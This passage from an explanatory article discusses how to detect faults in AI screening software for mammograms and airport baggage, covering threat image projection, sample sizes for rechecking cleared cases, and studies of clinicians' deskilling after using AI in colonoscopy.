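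The signals differ greatly in how quickly they would reveal a fault. A hypothetical site that screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds six cancers per 1,000 would find ten in an average month. If a fault made the software wrongly clear a tenth of them, radiologists would find nine. Monthly totals vary by about three through chance alone, so the site would need more than three years of data to be reasonably sure of the drop.

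The share of mammograms that the software tags as normal is much steadier. With about 1,700 examinations a month, it would typically vary by only about 1 percentage point. If a new X-ray machine raised it from 59% to 65%, staff would notice within weeks. But so few women have cancer that the share is almost useless for detecting missed cancers. Even if the software tagged every cancer as normal, the share would rise by only 0.6 points.

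ATMON can probably detect a likely cause of errors, such as new equipment, much sooner than the errors themselves. Vara could detect errors sooner by pooling results from its sites. At 250,000 screenings a month, a fault that made the system wrongly clear a tenth of the cancers would reduce detections by about 150 from 1,500, well beyond the ordinary variation. Pooled results would therefore reveal a bad update installed at all sites, but not a fault at one of them.

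Missed cancers may not be found for years. By the time a woman returns for her next screening, typically after two years, the software at the hypothetical site would have cleared nearly 24,000 women.

### Testing people with fictional threats

Airports get much faster feedback on their screeners from *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray system inserts stored pictures of weapons and bombs into images of real bags, typically 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system shows at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again with the fictional threat removed. The system records every hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

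Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the scores mean anything. They analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. Chance affects each score, since one screener may happen to get easier pictures than another. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners, from 0 (pure luck) to 1. It rises with the number of events according to a standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well:

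new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of the original test and *k* is how many times longer the new one is. About 100 events gave a reliability of 0.7, so 200 would give 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups of screeners, but researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining.

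The figure of 100 holds only if the pictures are hard enough. As the airport's average hit rate rose above 90%, screeners' scores bunched together near the top, and by the last six months it took 189 events to reach 0.7. Screeners may have improved or begun to recognise the pictures.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores can therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many threats a screener would catch, because real items were harder to find than projected ones.

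The researchers don't think projection can replace covert tests. A screener who learns that a bag holds no fictional threat may wrongly assume that it holds no real one. Covert tests also cover the officers who search bags by hand.

### Can the same method test a machine?

Software is in some ways easier to test than people. It can work through thousands of stored images overnight, and testers can pool results from every checkpoint that uses the same software version and equipment. With about 3,500 varied images, they could measure a hit rate of 90% to within 1 percentage point. With 100 test events for one screener, they could measure a hit rate of 80% only to within about 8 percentage points.

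Which parts of the system a test checks depends on where the test enters it. If screeners see only the images that raised an alarm, inserting a threat into those images tests the screeners but not the software that chose the images. To test the software, an airport would have to insert the threat before the software analyses the bag. This still wouldn't test the scanner, because a stored image doesn't pass through it. The software could score perfectly while a worn X-ray source was spoiling the images of real bags. To test the scanner and the software together, somebody has to send a bag containing a test object down the belt.

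Another difficulty is making the projected images realistic. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. As with synthetic images, software might learn to spot traces of the insertion instead of the threat. For explosives detectors, the picture must have the right densities as well as look right.

A fixed set of test images quickly loses its value as a measure of accuracy, especially if the manufacturer can train on it. But it can still reveal when an update has changed the system's decisions, because the same version should treat the same image the same way every time. No set of images can test for a kind of bomb that the testers haven't thought of.

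### How many cleared cases would someone have to recheck?

The most direct way to measure what software misses is to have people recheck a random sample of the cases it cleared. If the true miss rate is *p*, meaning the share of cleared cases that hold a threat or disease, the chance of finding no misses in *n* rechecks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the rechecks find nothing, you can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/*n*:

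| Rechecks with no misses | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared women have a cancer, radiologists would have to reread about 30,000 mammograms and find none. For the software to pass this test reliably, the true rate would have to be much lower than 1 in 10,000. At PRAIM's rate of 1 in 7,700, radiologists would find about four cancers. Even at 1 in 30,000, they would find at least one nearly two times in three, and a single missed cancer raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of mammograms reread.

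A national programme could manage this work. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged "normal", and at that rate 30,000 rechecks would take about 325 hours. A single site like the hypothetical one clears about 11,800 women a year, so it would need two and a half years to reach 30,000 even if it rechecked all of them. Pooling rechecks across sites solves this, but a good national average could hide one bad site. The count also has to start again after any update that changes how the software scores images.

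All of this assumes that the recheck finds every cancer in the sample. If radiologists spotted only 60% of them, they would need 50,000 rechecks instead of 30,000. They might well miss a larger share than usual, as screeners do when threats are rare. A programme could mix mammograms with known cancers into the sample, which would keep the radiologists alert and measure how many they catch.

A site can also test the software directly on known cancers, which takes far fewer images. If six women in 1,000 have a cancer and the software clears 59% of all women, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 cleared women means it clears about 1% of the cancers. By the same rule, 300 known cancers with no misses would be enough to show that it clears less than 1%. But the 300 must resemble the cancers the site will see, imaged on the machines it uses. A collection of cancers that radiologists found would leave out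 the ones they tend to miss.

Random rechecks of cleared bags are nearly useless for detecting whether a machine misses bombs. If one bag in a million held a bomb, officers who searched 30,000 cleared bags would find none about 97% of the time, even if the machine missed every bomb. Airports have to rely on inserted threats and covert tests instead.

### Can people still take over?

Stopping the software helps only if people can do its work. Vara's chief executive compares the system to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots, but pilots are already in the cockpit, while a site that returns to full reading may not have enough radiologists. If the site had been doing 410 to 820 readings per 1,000 women, double reading would multiply its workload by 2.4 to nearly 5. A programme that cuts its staff to match the smaller workload would not have enough radiologists to stop using the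 software.

The people who remain may also have lost some of their skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark such growths, then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

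Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done on days without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the extra work may have caused the drop. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

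Two other results in the study are also reasons for caution. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than their earlier rate without it. This could be because busier days or different patients had reduced detection generally, but it could also be because the software only partly made up for lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

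A 2026 study from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
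|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they had used AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as in Poland, where the odds fell by 31% after adjustment. However, these doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had no reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

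Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The effect may therefore wear off. That would be little help to a screening programme whose software had just failed, because its radiologists would have to read unaided the next morning. Their situation would be closer to that of the Polish doctors.

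*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring. One centre had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the rooms without it did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the software. The three studies don't establish that AI causes doctors to lose skill, but they give a programme enough reason to measure whether it does.

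Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals in which adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after the hospitals got AI for colonoscopy. An editorial published with the study warned that the software could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it.

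Some lost skills don't matter. Robert Wachter, who heads a department of medicine in San Francisco, tells Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the stethoscope made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because people must supervise it for as long as it is in use. Its performance can change as the world around it changes, and its supervisors have to be able to notice when that happens.

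Practising without the software is one way to preserve the skill. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Airports could similarly rotate screeners from lanes where they see only alarms to lanes where they view every image. In breast screening, radiologists could practise on the random sample of cleared mammograms that they need to recheck anyway, with known cancers added so that there are some to find.
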